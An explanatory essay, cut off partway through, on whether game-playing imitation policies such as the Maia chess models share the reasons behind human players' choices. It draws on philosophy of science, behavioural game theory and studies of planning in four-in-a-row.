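# Does a policy that imitates human play share the player's reasons? Matching behaviour and understanding mechanism

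## What it means to match a player's choices and to share the player's reasons

An imitation policy is a computer program that takes a game situation and returns the choice a person would probably make. Researchers build these programs from records of human play, in chess and in the small money games of economics experiments, and judge them by how often they agree with people. A program can agree with a player often but for different reasons. If it is then treated as a model of the player, it may predict the wrong choice in a situation the records left out. Philosophers and linguists debated an earlier version of this problem around 1970, when they disputed whether a grammar that produces all of a speaker's sentences must be the grammar in the speaker's head. Cognitive scientists have long had the same worry about computer simulations of human thought.

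### Training a policy to copy people

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines a policy, in the machine learning sense, as a function that gives a probability for every available action in each state of a task. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that policy π assigns to action a in state s. If a policy always makes the same move in a given position, that move has probability 1. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so a neural network and a printed lookup table can be the same policy.

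Most game programs are designed to win. The chess program Maia, described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), is designed to predict the move a human will play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the network design of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, but trained it on human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained nine versions, one for each band of player ratings, on 12 million games each.

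The usual way to train an imitation policy is behavioural cloning, which turns imitation into ordinary prediction. The policy becomes a classifier, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it: the situation is the input and the human's choice is the label. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network so as to minimise

average of −log π(human choice | situation)

over all the choices in the record. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, use the same formula to teach a robot to drive among pedestrians. With natural logarithms, a human choice to which the policy had given probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total before averaging, and one to which it had given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Minimising the average amounts to finding the policy under which the recorded choices were most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

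Suppose people in one situation chose Top seven times in ten. A policy that gives Top probability p then has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7. It rises to 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. So training moves the policy towards the frequencies with which people chose each option, including their mistakes, even where one option is plainly better.

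The formula leaves out how the person reached the choice and how the network reaches its probabilities, so two networks with the same π have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. The mathematical guarantees have the same limit, because they concern play and not the procedure that produces it. In a strong result of this kind, Foster and colleagues prove that if the set of candidate policies contains the expert's own, and the record holds n complete runs of the task, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy's play lies within 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n of the expert's. Here |Π| is the number of candidates, and the gap is a squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

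The average also covers only situations in the record. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a policy with a low loss on those situations can still go badly wrong when it acts on its own, because its choices may lead to situations the expert never met.

### Measuring the match

The behavioural match between a policy and a person is the rate at which they make the same choice over a stated set of situations. In chess this is usually called move-matching accuracy. The best figure is the 57.1% that *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports for its model Maia-3, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. Both figures are for the same 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess. The set excludes the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and all positions after a player first dropped below thirty seconds on the clock. A different selection could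 give a different figure for the same model. Two people of the same rating will often play different moves in the same position, so 100% is not a sensible target.

Matching a player here means making the same individual choices, which takes more than playing at the same level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested fifteen weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each limited in how many moves ahead it could search. Chess sites offer engines like these as opponents that people can beat. The weakened versions matched human moves only 33 to 41% of the time. The strongest of them best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players, so a shallower search does not reproduce what makes those players weak.

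When many people play the same game, researchers can compare how often people choose each option instead of comparing single moves. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two options for each player, and trained a network to predict what share of people would take each option. They found that the network predicted better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour, but they call it a "black box" that is less useful than those theories for understanding how people decided.

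### Two rules for one game

That understanding concerns the decision rule, the procedure that turns what a player takes in into a choice. A reason, as the word is used here, is a consideration that causes the choice, so that changing it would change the choice. A chess player who retreats a knight because a pawn attacks it would have left the knight alone had the pawn stood elsewhere. (Philosophers also use "reason" for what would justify a choice, which is a separate matter.)

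A small game shows how rules and choices can come apart. Two players choose once, at the same moment, and both can see all the payoffs. The row player picks Top or Bottom, the column player picks Left or Right, and the row player receives:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Bottom | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The game has two versions, which differ only in the column player's payoffs. Whatever the row player does, the column player does better with Left in game A and with Right in game B.

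A player who follows the averaging rule chooses the option with the best average payoff, as if the opponent acted at random. In both games that option is Top, which averages 5 while Bottom averages 4. A player who follows the prediction rule uses the opponent's payoffs to work out what the opponent will do, then chooses the best reply. In game A, this player expects Left and chooses Top, which gives a payoff of 8 rather than 4. In game B, the player expects Right and chooses Bottom, which gives 4 rather than 2. Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play, calls the first a level-1 player and the second a level-2 player, because the second replies to an opponent who is at level 1.

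| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule | Top | Top |
| Prediction rule | Top | Bottom |

Suppose a person uses the prediction rule and has only ever played game A, choosing Top every time. A policy that follows the averaging rule matches this record with zero loss, and so does one that plays Top without reading the payoffs. More data from game A can't distinguish either policy from the person's rule. The averaging policy's match rate depends on the mix of games, even though the policy itself stays the same. It matches the person 90% of the time if one game in ten is a B game, and 50% of the time if half are.

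The person nonetheless had that reason in game A. The column player's payoffs caused the choice of Top, and we can find this out by changing only those payoffs, as in the step from A to B. Such an experimental change is called an intervention. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar condition in its account of strategic play. A model that responds to a forecast of the opponent must, at least sometimes, choose differently when the opponent's payoffs change.

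Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, ran the same design on a larger scale. They tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option without any written reasoning, on games with three options a side. In what they call aligned games, such as game A, the option with the best average is also the right reply to a rational opponent. In misleading games, such as game B, the right reply is a different option. Jev picked the right option in 77 to 93% of aligned games, depending on how many steps of reasoning the game required. In misleading games it was right 28 to 37% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, and mostly chose the option with the best average. An experimenter who tested only aligned games could easily have concluded that Jev foresees the opponent's move. Even after testing both kinds, Yang and colleagues claim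 only to describe what Jev does, and leave open how it works inside.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Game B separates the averaging rule from the prediction rule because their outputs differ there, but some pairs of rules never differ in output. A player who compares totals instead of averages, 10 for Top against 8 for Bottom, would make the same choice as the averaging rule in every game of this form. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses a computer that receives a number n and returns (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, which is 126 for n = 6 and 727 for n = 7. A second program ends with + (2n − n) in place of + n. The two programs give the same output for every n, but the second performs a step that the first doesn't.

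Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same procedure over the same representations. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, takes the distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who proposed to test for strong equivalence by looking at intermediate steps, relative difficulty and errors. In Dawson's version the systems must also share an architecture, meaning the basic operations from which the procedure is built. They need not share a physical make-up, so the definition allows a program on a silicon chip to be strongly equivalent to a person. Buller's stricter test requires each intermediate state of one procedure to correspond to exactly one state of the other, and the states to follow one another in corresponding order.

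The averaging and prediction rules are therefore weakly equivalent over game A alone, but not over A and B together. Comparing averages and comparing totals are weakly equivalent in every such game, though never strongly equivalent. But it would be odd to say that a player who compares totals has different reasons from one who compares averages, since both choose because of their own payoffs and ignore the opponent's. Sharing a player's reasons seems to require less than strong equivalence, but more than agreement over the recorded situations.

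Imitation policies rarely reach even weak equivalence with people, and comparisons between two of them usually rest on equal accuracy, which is a looser standard. d'Eon and colleagues compared two networks on 26,553 human choices in 366 games. Each network had a first stage meant to capture play that does not reason about the opponent. In the older network, GameNet, that stage was flexible enough to reason about the opponent anyway. They proved that the first stage of the new network, ElementaryNet, could not. When both networks had a further stage that explicitly responded to the opponent's predicted play, they predicted people's choices about equally well, although they divided the computation differently between their stages. Without the further stage, ElementaryNet did worse than a model with two adjustable numbers, so the choices did provide some evidence about what a good model must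 contain.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) draws a closely related distinction for language, between rules that fit a speaker's behaviour and rules that guide it. He imagines two grammars of English, one in the style of the Latin grammarians and one a streamlined modern system, that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, since both describe it truly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Guiding, for Quine, is "a matter of cause and effect", and it requires that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers,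 but neither guides it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted something in between, rules that speakers have in mind but cannot state. Quine asked what could count as evidence for such rules. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent one divides it into A and BC. Quine argued that asking native speakers which division is right doesn't help, because the question has no clear meaning until someone has said what would make a division right. He did not rule out the idea of such rules, but he wanted it tied to something observable beyond speakers' verdicts on which sentences are well formed, such as their willingness to accept some ways of transforming a sentence and not others.

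People who have played only game A are like the Danish boys, in that two rules fit all of them and their choices don't show which rule guides whom. Their case is easier in one respect, because game B can separate the two rules, whereas the two grammars by stipulation never disagree. The case is harder for an imitation network like Maia, which outputs moves but cannot state a rule, while the boys can recite what they learned at school. In Quine's strict sense, no rule guides the network. Whether it shares a player's reasons is therefore a question about the middle ground between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Quine distrusted that middle ground, and defining a reason by intervention is one attempt at the criterion he wanted for it.

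Analysts who want a readable account of such a network often fit a surrogate tree to its choices. The tree is a short flowchart of questions about the situation, with each branch ending in a choice.

### Three views

There are three main views of what a match in choices can establish. The first is that a policy has the player's reasons, in the only sense worth asking about, if it reliably chooses as the player does across the situations that matter. The second, more cautious view is that a close match narrows down the possible mechanisms, because few procedures could reproduce human choices, including errors, over a large and varied range of situations. The third is that reasons are inner causes, so only evidence about what happens between the situation and the choice can show whether the policy and the player share them.

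## The view that matching choices is enough

The best-known defence of this view comes from economics. In textbook theory, firms set output where marginal cost equals marginal revenue, so that one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. Critics in the 1940s objected that businessmen do not decide that way. Milton Friedman replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that the objection missed the point. An expert billiard player, he wrote, shoots "as if he knew the complicated mathematical formulas" for the best paths of the balls. Nobody supposes he solves them, and if asked he may say that he "just figures it out". We can still predict his shots by solving the formulas ourselves, because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow reach nearly the same result. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they were maximising their returns, and that those that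 don't tend to go out of business.

### Predicting without the mechanism

Friedman thought a theory's assumptions should be judged by whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and that we can find this out only by checking the theory's predictions. His example from physics is the formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum. The formula works for a ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather dropped from the same roof or for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air there is thinner and so closer to a vacuum. We could not have worked out where the formula applies by measuring the air pressure. Friedman therefore counted the circumstances in which a hypothesis holds as part of the hypothesis. Similarly, a claim that a policy matches a player's behaviour means little unless it specifies the situations in which they match.

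He also considered the rule that leaves grow around a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight. The rule predicts well, though leaves don't actually seek anything. Friedman preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow, because it belongs to a wider theory whose predictions have passed more tests. On this account, a mechanism is worth knowing when it helps us predict more.

This modest claim makes the mechanism irrelevant only to a particular purpose. There may still be a fact about how the billiard player aims, and a coach might need to know it. For imitation, the argument from expertise is limited because it gives us reason to expect that skilled people will get things right, but not that we can predict their mistakes. Chess engines are the closest equivalent to the billiard formulas, and they predict people rather badly. Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, did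 better than Stockfish when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested it, but still matched at most 46% of human moves. Imitation policies are built without Friedman's assumption that people play as if they were optimal, but they are still judged by his test of whether the predictions are accurate.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer narrowed the argument in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), which they wrote against proposals to test economic theories with brain scans. In standard theory, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means that they would choose tea if offered both. Economic models, read this way, "make no assumptions and draw no conclusions about the physiology of the brain", so brain data can't refute them the way choices can. Gul and Pesendorfer had no objection to psychology suggesting new models, as long as those models then fit people's choices.

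Their position is less restrictive than it may sound. The averaging rule and the prediction rule disagree about game B, so a choice in game B is exactly the kind of evidence they ask for. What they would not accept as a refutation of either is a record showing that the player never looked at the opponent's payoffs. (The economist Vincent Crawford, who uses such records, disputes this.)

### Reasons as patterns in behaviour

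The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a much stronger claim. We can predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up, from what it was built to do, or by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would be rational to do. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance, and his favourite example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict the computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits, but a competent player can often predict it by asking which move is best for someone who wants to win.

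In *True Believers* (1981) Dennett argued that having beliefs consists only in being "reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". On this view, you have a reason if it is part of the interpretation that best predicts what you do. If a row player dependably switches from Top to Bottom when the column player's payoffs change from those of game A to those of game B, the row player's reasons include the column player's payoffs, whatever process produces the switch.

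An anecdote Dennett told in the 1970s shows why this view is attractive. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was accurate, and useful to anyone playing against the program. Yet the code contained no such policy or reason, and the tendency emerged from many routines working together. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett also accepted the view's uncomfortable consequence that two different sets of beliefs might fit a person about equally well, with no deeper fact to make one of them right.

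Friedman, Gul and Pesendorfer give this strong claim no support, because a fact can be irrelevant to an economist's purpose and still be a fact. Support has to come from particular cases, and some do favour the claim, such as the case of the two players who compare totals and averages.

Dennett's standard also demands far more than a high score on recorded games. It requires reliable prediction in situations that could arise as well as those that did, so a policy that has matched a person only in game A has not met it. A defender of the strong claim can therefore accept the test by intervention, since it uses only choices. But the defender denies that anything about the player's reasons could still be unknown once all such tests are done.

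### What matching has achieved in chess

The best evidence for the modest claim comes from chess, where programs trained only to match human moves have improved steadily for six years. The nine networks of the original Maia matched between 46% and 53% of moves, depending on which network predicted which players. Each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from, a pattern that neither Stockfish nor Leela showed at any strength. The worst Maia result equalled the best Leela result. Maia was also generally better than Leela at predicting large mistakes. Maia chooses moves without looking ahead, and when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search through future moves, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

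Maia's nine separate networks may predict that players at one rating will find the right move, slightly better players will miss it, and still better players will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. It matched 53.25% of moves, against 51.4% for the best of the original networks on the same positions. It also improved on a kind of likeness that move matching doesn't measure, as its probability for the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

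In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it, as a language model predicts the next word. Training began from the weights of the language model GPT-2 and used 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. It matched 55.7% of human moves. A second version searches ahead, and searches longer where a person would think longer. In a trial with 2,412 human opponents, that version's playing strength was on average within 49 rating points of theirs. Monroe and colleagues list its match rate as 55.9%, almost the same as the first version's, although only the second version calculates variations.

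Monroe and colleagues' model, Maia-3, represents each of the 64 squares separately and takes in the current position and the seven before it. It reaches its 57.1% with 79 million parameters, compared with Allie's 355 million. The model in *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) has only 15.3 million parameters, and it reads the last twenty moves and the player's clock. It matched 55.23% of moves, compared with 52.85% for the same design without the clock and 47.61% without the clock or the past moves. So the preceding moves and the time left both help to predict what people play.

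| Model | Reported match | Positions tested | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 46–53% | December 2019, nine rating bands, no very fast games | First five moves by each player; moves with under 30 seconds left |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 53.25% | Same month, average of three skill groups | As for Maia |
| Allie (2024) | 55.7% | Blitz games from 2022, ratings balanced | First five moves by each player; moves under time pressure |
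| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% | Same positions as Allie | As for Allie |
| Otter (2026) | 55.23% | Rapid games from February 2025, eleven rating bands in equal numbers | Openings kept in |

(Monroe and colleagues describe the cut in Allie's test set as ten moves, where Zhang and colleagues, who made the set, give five. The two agree if the ten are counted one player at a time.)

The second column doesn't support ranking Otter two points ahead of Maia-2 and just behind Allie, because a model's score depends on the positions used to test it. Maia-2 scores 52.0% on Allie's positions, more than a point below its score on its own. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, show the effect most clearly, because they kept the model fixed and changed only the test. They ran Maia-3 on games from May 2026. With filters like those of its original test, it matched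 57.46% of moves. When they put the openings and time scrambles back in, it matched 57.04%, and when they added slower and faster games, it matched 55.45%. That two-point fall is larger than the gap between Maia-3 and Allie.

Kumar S compared Otter with the published figure for Maia-2 but did not run Maia-2 on Otter's positions. The openings probably lowered Otter's score, since it matched only 52.1% of each player's first five moves. Leaving those moves out, as the other tests do, would raise the score to about 55.8%, calculated from Kumar S's breakdown. The speed of the games and the mix of ratings would still differ. Only the models tested on Allie's positions can be ranked with any confidence.

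### Which likeness counts

Nobody knows how close 57% is to the best possible score. Tang and colleagues put the ceiling "far below 100%", because even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. If a person chooses Top seven times in ten, a program that must name one option does best by always saying Top, and it will be right 70% of the time. In chess the ceiling is the average, over all positions, of how often people play the most popular move. Few positions after the opening recur often enough to measure this. The ceiling also depends on what the program takes into account, because knowing a player's clock and recent moves makes the player easier to predict.

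Now suppose a program copies the person perfectly and picks Top at random seven times in ten. It will agree with the person with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while the program that never varies scores 70%. Rautureau's thesis on measures of likeness, *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, makes the general point that move matching favours policies that always play one "best move", even when the person being copied has several. The training loss ranks the two programs correctly, since it is lowest for the perfect copy. Tang and colleagues report perplexity, a measure derived from that loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely moves that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. Maia-2 lowered it from 4.67 to 4.07.

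Counting only a program's single best guess misrepresents mistakes more than other moves. Otter predicts too few blunders because, as Kumar S explains, a program that names the most common move will rarely name a rare error. Dziwniel and Lu found a similar fault with a different cause. They trained two networks the same way, except that only one received the clock, and the overall match rates were close, at 56.19% and 55.46%. But in positions where the human had almost no time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the network with the clock 11.4%, and the network without it 9.5%. When the researchers kept the same positions but gave the network with the clock a reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

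That experiment is awkward for anyone who trusts a single match rate, since a gap of less than one point concealed the absence of a whole cause of human play. It is less awkward for the view that choices are enough, because it was a test on choices that exposed the gap. (Whether a shortage of time is a player's *reason* is another matter. It may be a reason to play a quick, safe move, but nobody blunders for that reason.)

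It also matters whose choices the policy matches. Rautureau compares a policy fitted to a whole population to "a hypothetical crowd voting to select the next move". In Lichess games from 2017, the pooled policy spread its choices more widely than individual players did on average. Suppose half the people playing game B follow the averaging rule and half the prediction rule. A policy trained on all of them will play Top half the time, which matches the crowd's frequencies exactly but not those of any person in it. This doesn't matter for forecasting the crowd, but it is a difficulty for Dennett's claim, because the interpretation that best predicts the policy is not the one that best predicts any of the people.

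The obvious fix is to compare the policy with individual players. Rautureau tried this by testing whether a program could pass for one more member of a population of players. The test failed, classing 59% of the real players as outliers even at its best settings.

### Whether people notice

Friedman would choose the measure to suit the purpose. If the purpose is to build an opponent that feels human, the people who play against it are the natural judges. Van Ham (2025) asked such players for their judgements in *Human-like AI in Strategy Games*, partly because he doubted move matching, which counts different actions as a mismatch even when they serve the same strategy, and identical actions as a match even when they serve different strategies.

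The study used a simple turn-based game in which each side tries to destroy the other's tower. It summarised a player's style by the balance of attack, management (defence and resources) and exploration. Each participant played three games against one of three opponents. One opponent followed a script. The other two had learned by playing against it, without any human data, and their styles were much closer to those of people. On a statistical measure of distance from human style, they scored 0.64 and 0.92, compared with 3.00 for the scripted opponent. After each game, participants rated how human-like their opponent had been.

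Participants did not rate the two learned opponents as more human than the script, and how closely an opponent's style matched human style did not predict its rating. They gave higher ratings to opponents they found intelligent and fair, and those two impressions together accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings.

Only 27 people finished all three games, or about nine for each opponent, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Matching three summary statistics is also a much coarser kind of similarity than matching individual moves, and none of the opponents was an imitation policy. The result is evidence against the assumption that human-like statistics make an opponent seem human, but it is little evidence about Maia or Allie.

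There is little direct evidence on the chess programs. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned human challengers on Lichess to Maia or Maia-2 and recorded how often they asked for another game. The rates were 40.3% for Maia and 41.2% for Maia-2. People may want a rematch for many reasons besides thinking their opponent played like a person. Dziwniel and Lu did not test their model against human opponents, but they cite a complaint from people who had played Allie that it took too long to move when only one move was reasonable.

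## The view that a close match narrows down the mechanism

Choosing Bottom in game B rules out the averaging rule, and a few hundred more games with varied payoffs would rule out most other rules anyone might propose. On the cautious view, a close match is therefore evidence about mechanism, and stronger evidence when the match was harder to achieve.

### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call the general idea the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike any two of those systems are likely to be. In their example, many different image-processing networks can tell one simple shape from another on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories.

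Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every system that can do the harder one can also do the easier one. Matching a person in games A and B is therefore harder than matching the person in game A alone. By this definition, the harder task can't have more solutions than the easier one, which is why they call their principle a tautology.

The definition does not guarantee that the remaining solutions resemble each other. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, points out that a few very different solutions can be more diverse than many nearly identical ones. Suppose a hundred near-copies of the averaging rule and one quite different rule all fit an easy task. If a harder task eliminates all but one of the copies, the two remaining rules are still just as different from each other.

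So we need evidence that solutions converge, and Cao and Yamins take theirs mainly from research on vision. Researchers trained networks to name the objects in photographs, without using any brain data. A linear transformation of the networks' internal activity then predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex better than any earlier model had. Untrained networks did worse, and so did layers that corresponded to the wrong brain area. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be a kind of miracle if the networks and the brain had nothing important in common, because there are vastly more ways to get the neurons' responses wrong than right. They accept that success at an easy prediction would not support this conclusion.

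Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of the principle into theorems about artificial networks. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of units there that must respond nonlinearly for the network to do the task. Suppose the layer has d units in one network, and a linear map plus a constant converts that network's activity into another network's, both at this layer and at the next. Then, under some technical conditions, at least a fraction m/d of those units have individual counterparts in the second network. If the task requires 60 of 80 units to respond nonlinearly, at least three-quarters of the 80 have one-to-one counterparts.

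A further theorem assumes only that the networks agree at the final layer, and works backwards from there. It holds for almost all parameter settings, provided the networks are minimal, which roughly means they have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains are minimal and whether learning tends to produce the settings it excludes.

Two systems may also be alike at one level of description and different at another. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar over time, while their internal connections became more different. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains that Cao and Yamins's standard for a good model does not require its internal structure to be identical to its target's, so this result is compatible with their standard. A looser standard also suits a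 question about reasons, as with the players who compare totals and averages.

### Is predicting people hard in the right way?

The argument works only if the task is hard enough, and it isn't obvious how hard that is. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes 400 networks that learned to reproduce a time interval and found several types of solution. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and loss function also arrived at structurally different solutions. A defender of contravariance can answer that these tasks were too easy, but without an independent measure of difficulty, the same answer could be used to dismiss any counterexample. Cao and Yamins's definition of difficulty only ranks pairs of tasks, and Yamins and Nayebi list a standard scale of difficulty among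 what the field still needs.

Cao and Yamins expect similar solutions only from systems that do the same task with the same resources, and people play games with limited time, memory and attention. Chess is hard, and both Stockfish and human experts play it well, yet Stockfish predicts human moves poorly. Cao and Yamins suggest using networks just large enough for the task, because spare capacity leaves room for other solutions. But researchers who want the closest match to human choices have a reason to keep enlarging a network until the match stops improving.

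An imitation policy and a player don't even have quite the same task, since the player is trying to win and the policy's training rewards only prediction of what the player does. The hope is that a policy can't reproduce people's mistakes as well as their good moves without something like people's limits. That is plausible, but no policy has clearly succeeded at it. Even if the ceiling in chess is well below 100%, a match of 57% may leave room for many different mechanisms. (Variety can add to the constraint as well as difficulty, which is part of the appeal of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments.)

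### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

A more direct way to use the constraint is to write down a mechanism, fit it to people's moves, and then check it against something other than moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using four-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses played on a four-by-nine board. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

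The model scores each position by counting patterns that could lead to a win, such as three pieces in a row, and adding up the counts with a weight for each kind of pattern. It then searches ahead. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, which score 2.3 and 1.8. The model first considers White's replies to the move that scores 2.3. If White's best reply would lower Black's score to 0.3, the move's value becomes 0.3, and the model next considers the move that scores 1.8. It repeats this many times and drops branches with poor scores. To produce mistakes like a person's, the model adds random noise to the scores and randomly leaves out some patterns.

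Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of forty people who had played against each other, and it predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from the fitting. They compared it with 22 alternatives, some of which lacked one of its parts, and found that the pattern scores, the search and the oversights were all necessary.

They then compared the model with how people reached their moves. With an added rule for when to stop searching, its predictions of how long players thought about each move had an average correlation of 0.35 with the actual times. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares that the model's search visited resembled the squares the players looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. These correlations are moderate, but they had fitted the model to choices, not to thinking times or eye movements. This is good evidence that choices in a fairly hard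 game can point towards the right kind of mechanism, though it would have been weaker without the checks against thinking times and eye movements.

The model also measures planning depth, the length of the sequence of best moves for both sides in the tree it builds. Over five sessions, 30 learners' estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Estimated depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a phone version of the game.

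To test the measure, the researchers gave other players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if it reflects the amount of thinking, but the players did not play any better. One explanation, based on the fitted model, is that they overlooked more patterns when they had the most time, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra search.

The players' moves support the claim that experts plan further ahead than novices, but they don't establish how far either group plans. The best fit was a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players reported or earlier studies found, partly because the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A rule that stops the search sooner lowers the estimated depth, and the players' choices aren't enough to determine where the stopping threshold should be. The estimated depth increased with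 practice across a range of thresholds.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in an old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Recognising patterns may help players look ahead. In a memory experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Someone who takes in those patterns more quickly could evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

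### A network as a guide to theory

A model may fail to predict a move because the model is wrong or because the player did something unpredictable. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, used imitation networks to separate these possibilities. Their data came from 10.9 million games on the phone version, in which people played against a computer.

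They began by estimating how predictable the moves were. They trained 25 networks to predict a person's next move from the position alone, with between 5 and 80 layers and between 200 and 4,000 units per layer. The largest predicted 41.71% of moves in games it had not seen. By that size further layers or units made little difference, so Kuperwajs and colleagues took its performance as a rough upper limit for any model. The search model, with one set of parameters for all the players, predicted 34.88%. (The 40.8% from the laboratory is not comparable, because there each person had a separate set.)

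Kuperwajs and colleagues then checked whether the network's moves resembled people's in other ways. They measured how far moves were from the centre and from other pieces, and how often moves created or blocked a threat. The network's averages were almost the same as people's throughout the game.

They could then use the network to look for faults in the search model. Comparing the model directly with the players would have helped little. The model's preferred move differed from the player's in 2.7 million positions, and most positions after the opening occurred only once, so nobody could tell a slip from a habit. The network had learned from many similar positions, so its probabilities estimated what people in general would do, even in a position that only one person had reached. The researchers ranked positions by how much the network's probabilities differed from the model's, inspected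 the largest differences by eye, and grouped positions that seemed to have something in common.

For each group they proposed a missing mechanism and added it to the search model. They checked that the change corrected the positions that had prompted it, then refitted the model and tested it on games held back from training. They tried three changes:

- **Opening moves.** People often start in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. A preference for corners on the first move improved the model slightly.
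- **Defence.** The model often failed to block an immediate loss because it scored attacking moves elsewhere so highly that it dropped the block from its search before examining it. An extra weight for immediate threats largely corrected this.
- **Dead patterns.** People sometimes build or block a row that no longer has room to become four. When the researchers added such patterns to the scores, the model did no better than with the defensive weight alone.

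Kuperwajs and colleagues think they would have found it almost impossible to notice the fault in the model's defence without the network, because it arose from an interaction between the scoring and the search. But the network only showed where the model went wrong. The researchers had to work out why, and a different repair, perhaps to the rule for dropping branches, might have corrected the same positions. With dead patterns, the network also revealed a real difference between the model and people, but the obvious explanation for it did not improve the predictions overall.

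Most of the gap also remains unexplained. The search model's average loss per move was 0.300 higher than the network's, and the defensive version reduced that difference by 0.031, or about a tenth.

The network predicts people better than the search model does, although nothing in its design searches through future moves. This is a further difficulty for the argument from constraint, because response times and eye movements suggest that people do search. Training may have produced something equivalent to search inside the network, but its match rate doesn't show whether it did. The system that matches people more closely may therefore have the less human-like mechanism. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues more generally that predictive accuracy trades off against understanding. In four-in-a-row, the researchers got some of both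 by keeping the accurate network separate from the readable search model and using the network to correct the model.

### Explaining a network with simpler models

Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, used readable models to describe what a network had learned. Their data came from 965 people doing a bandit task, in which they repeatedly chose one of four doors and received points. The points behind each door drifted slowly over 150 rounds, so players had to keep track of which door was best.

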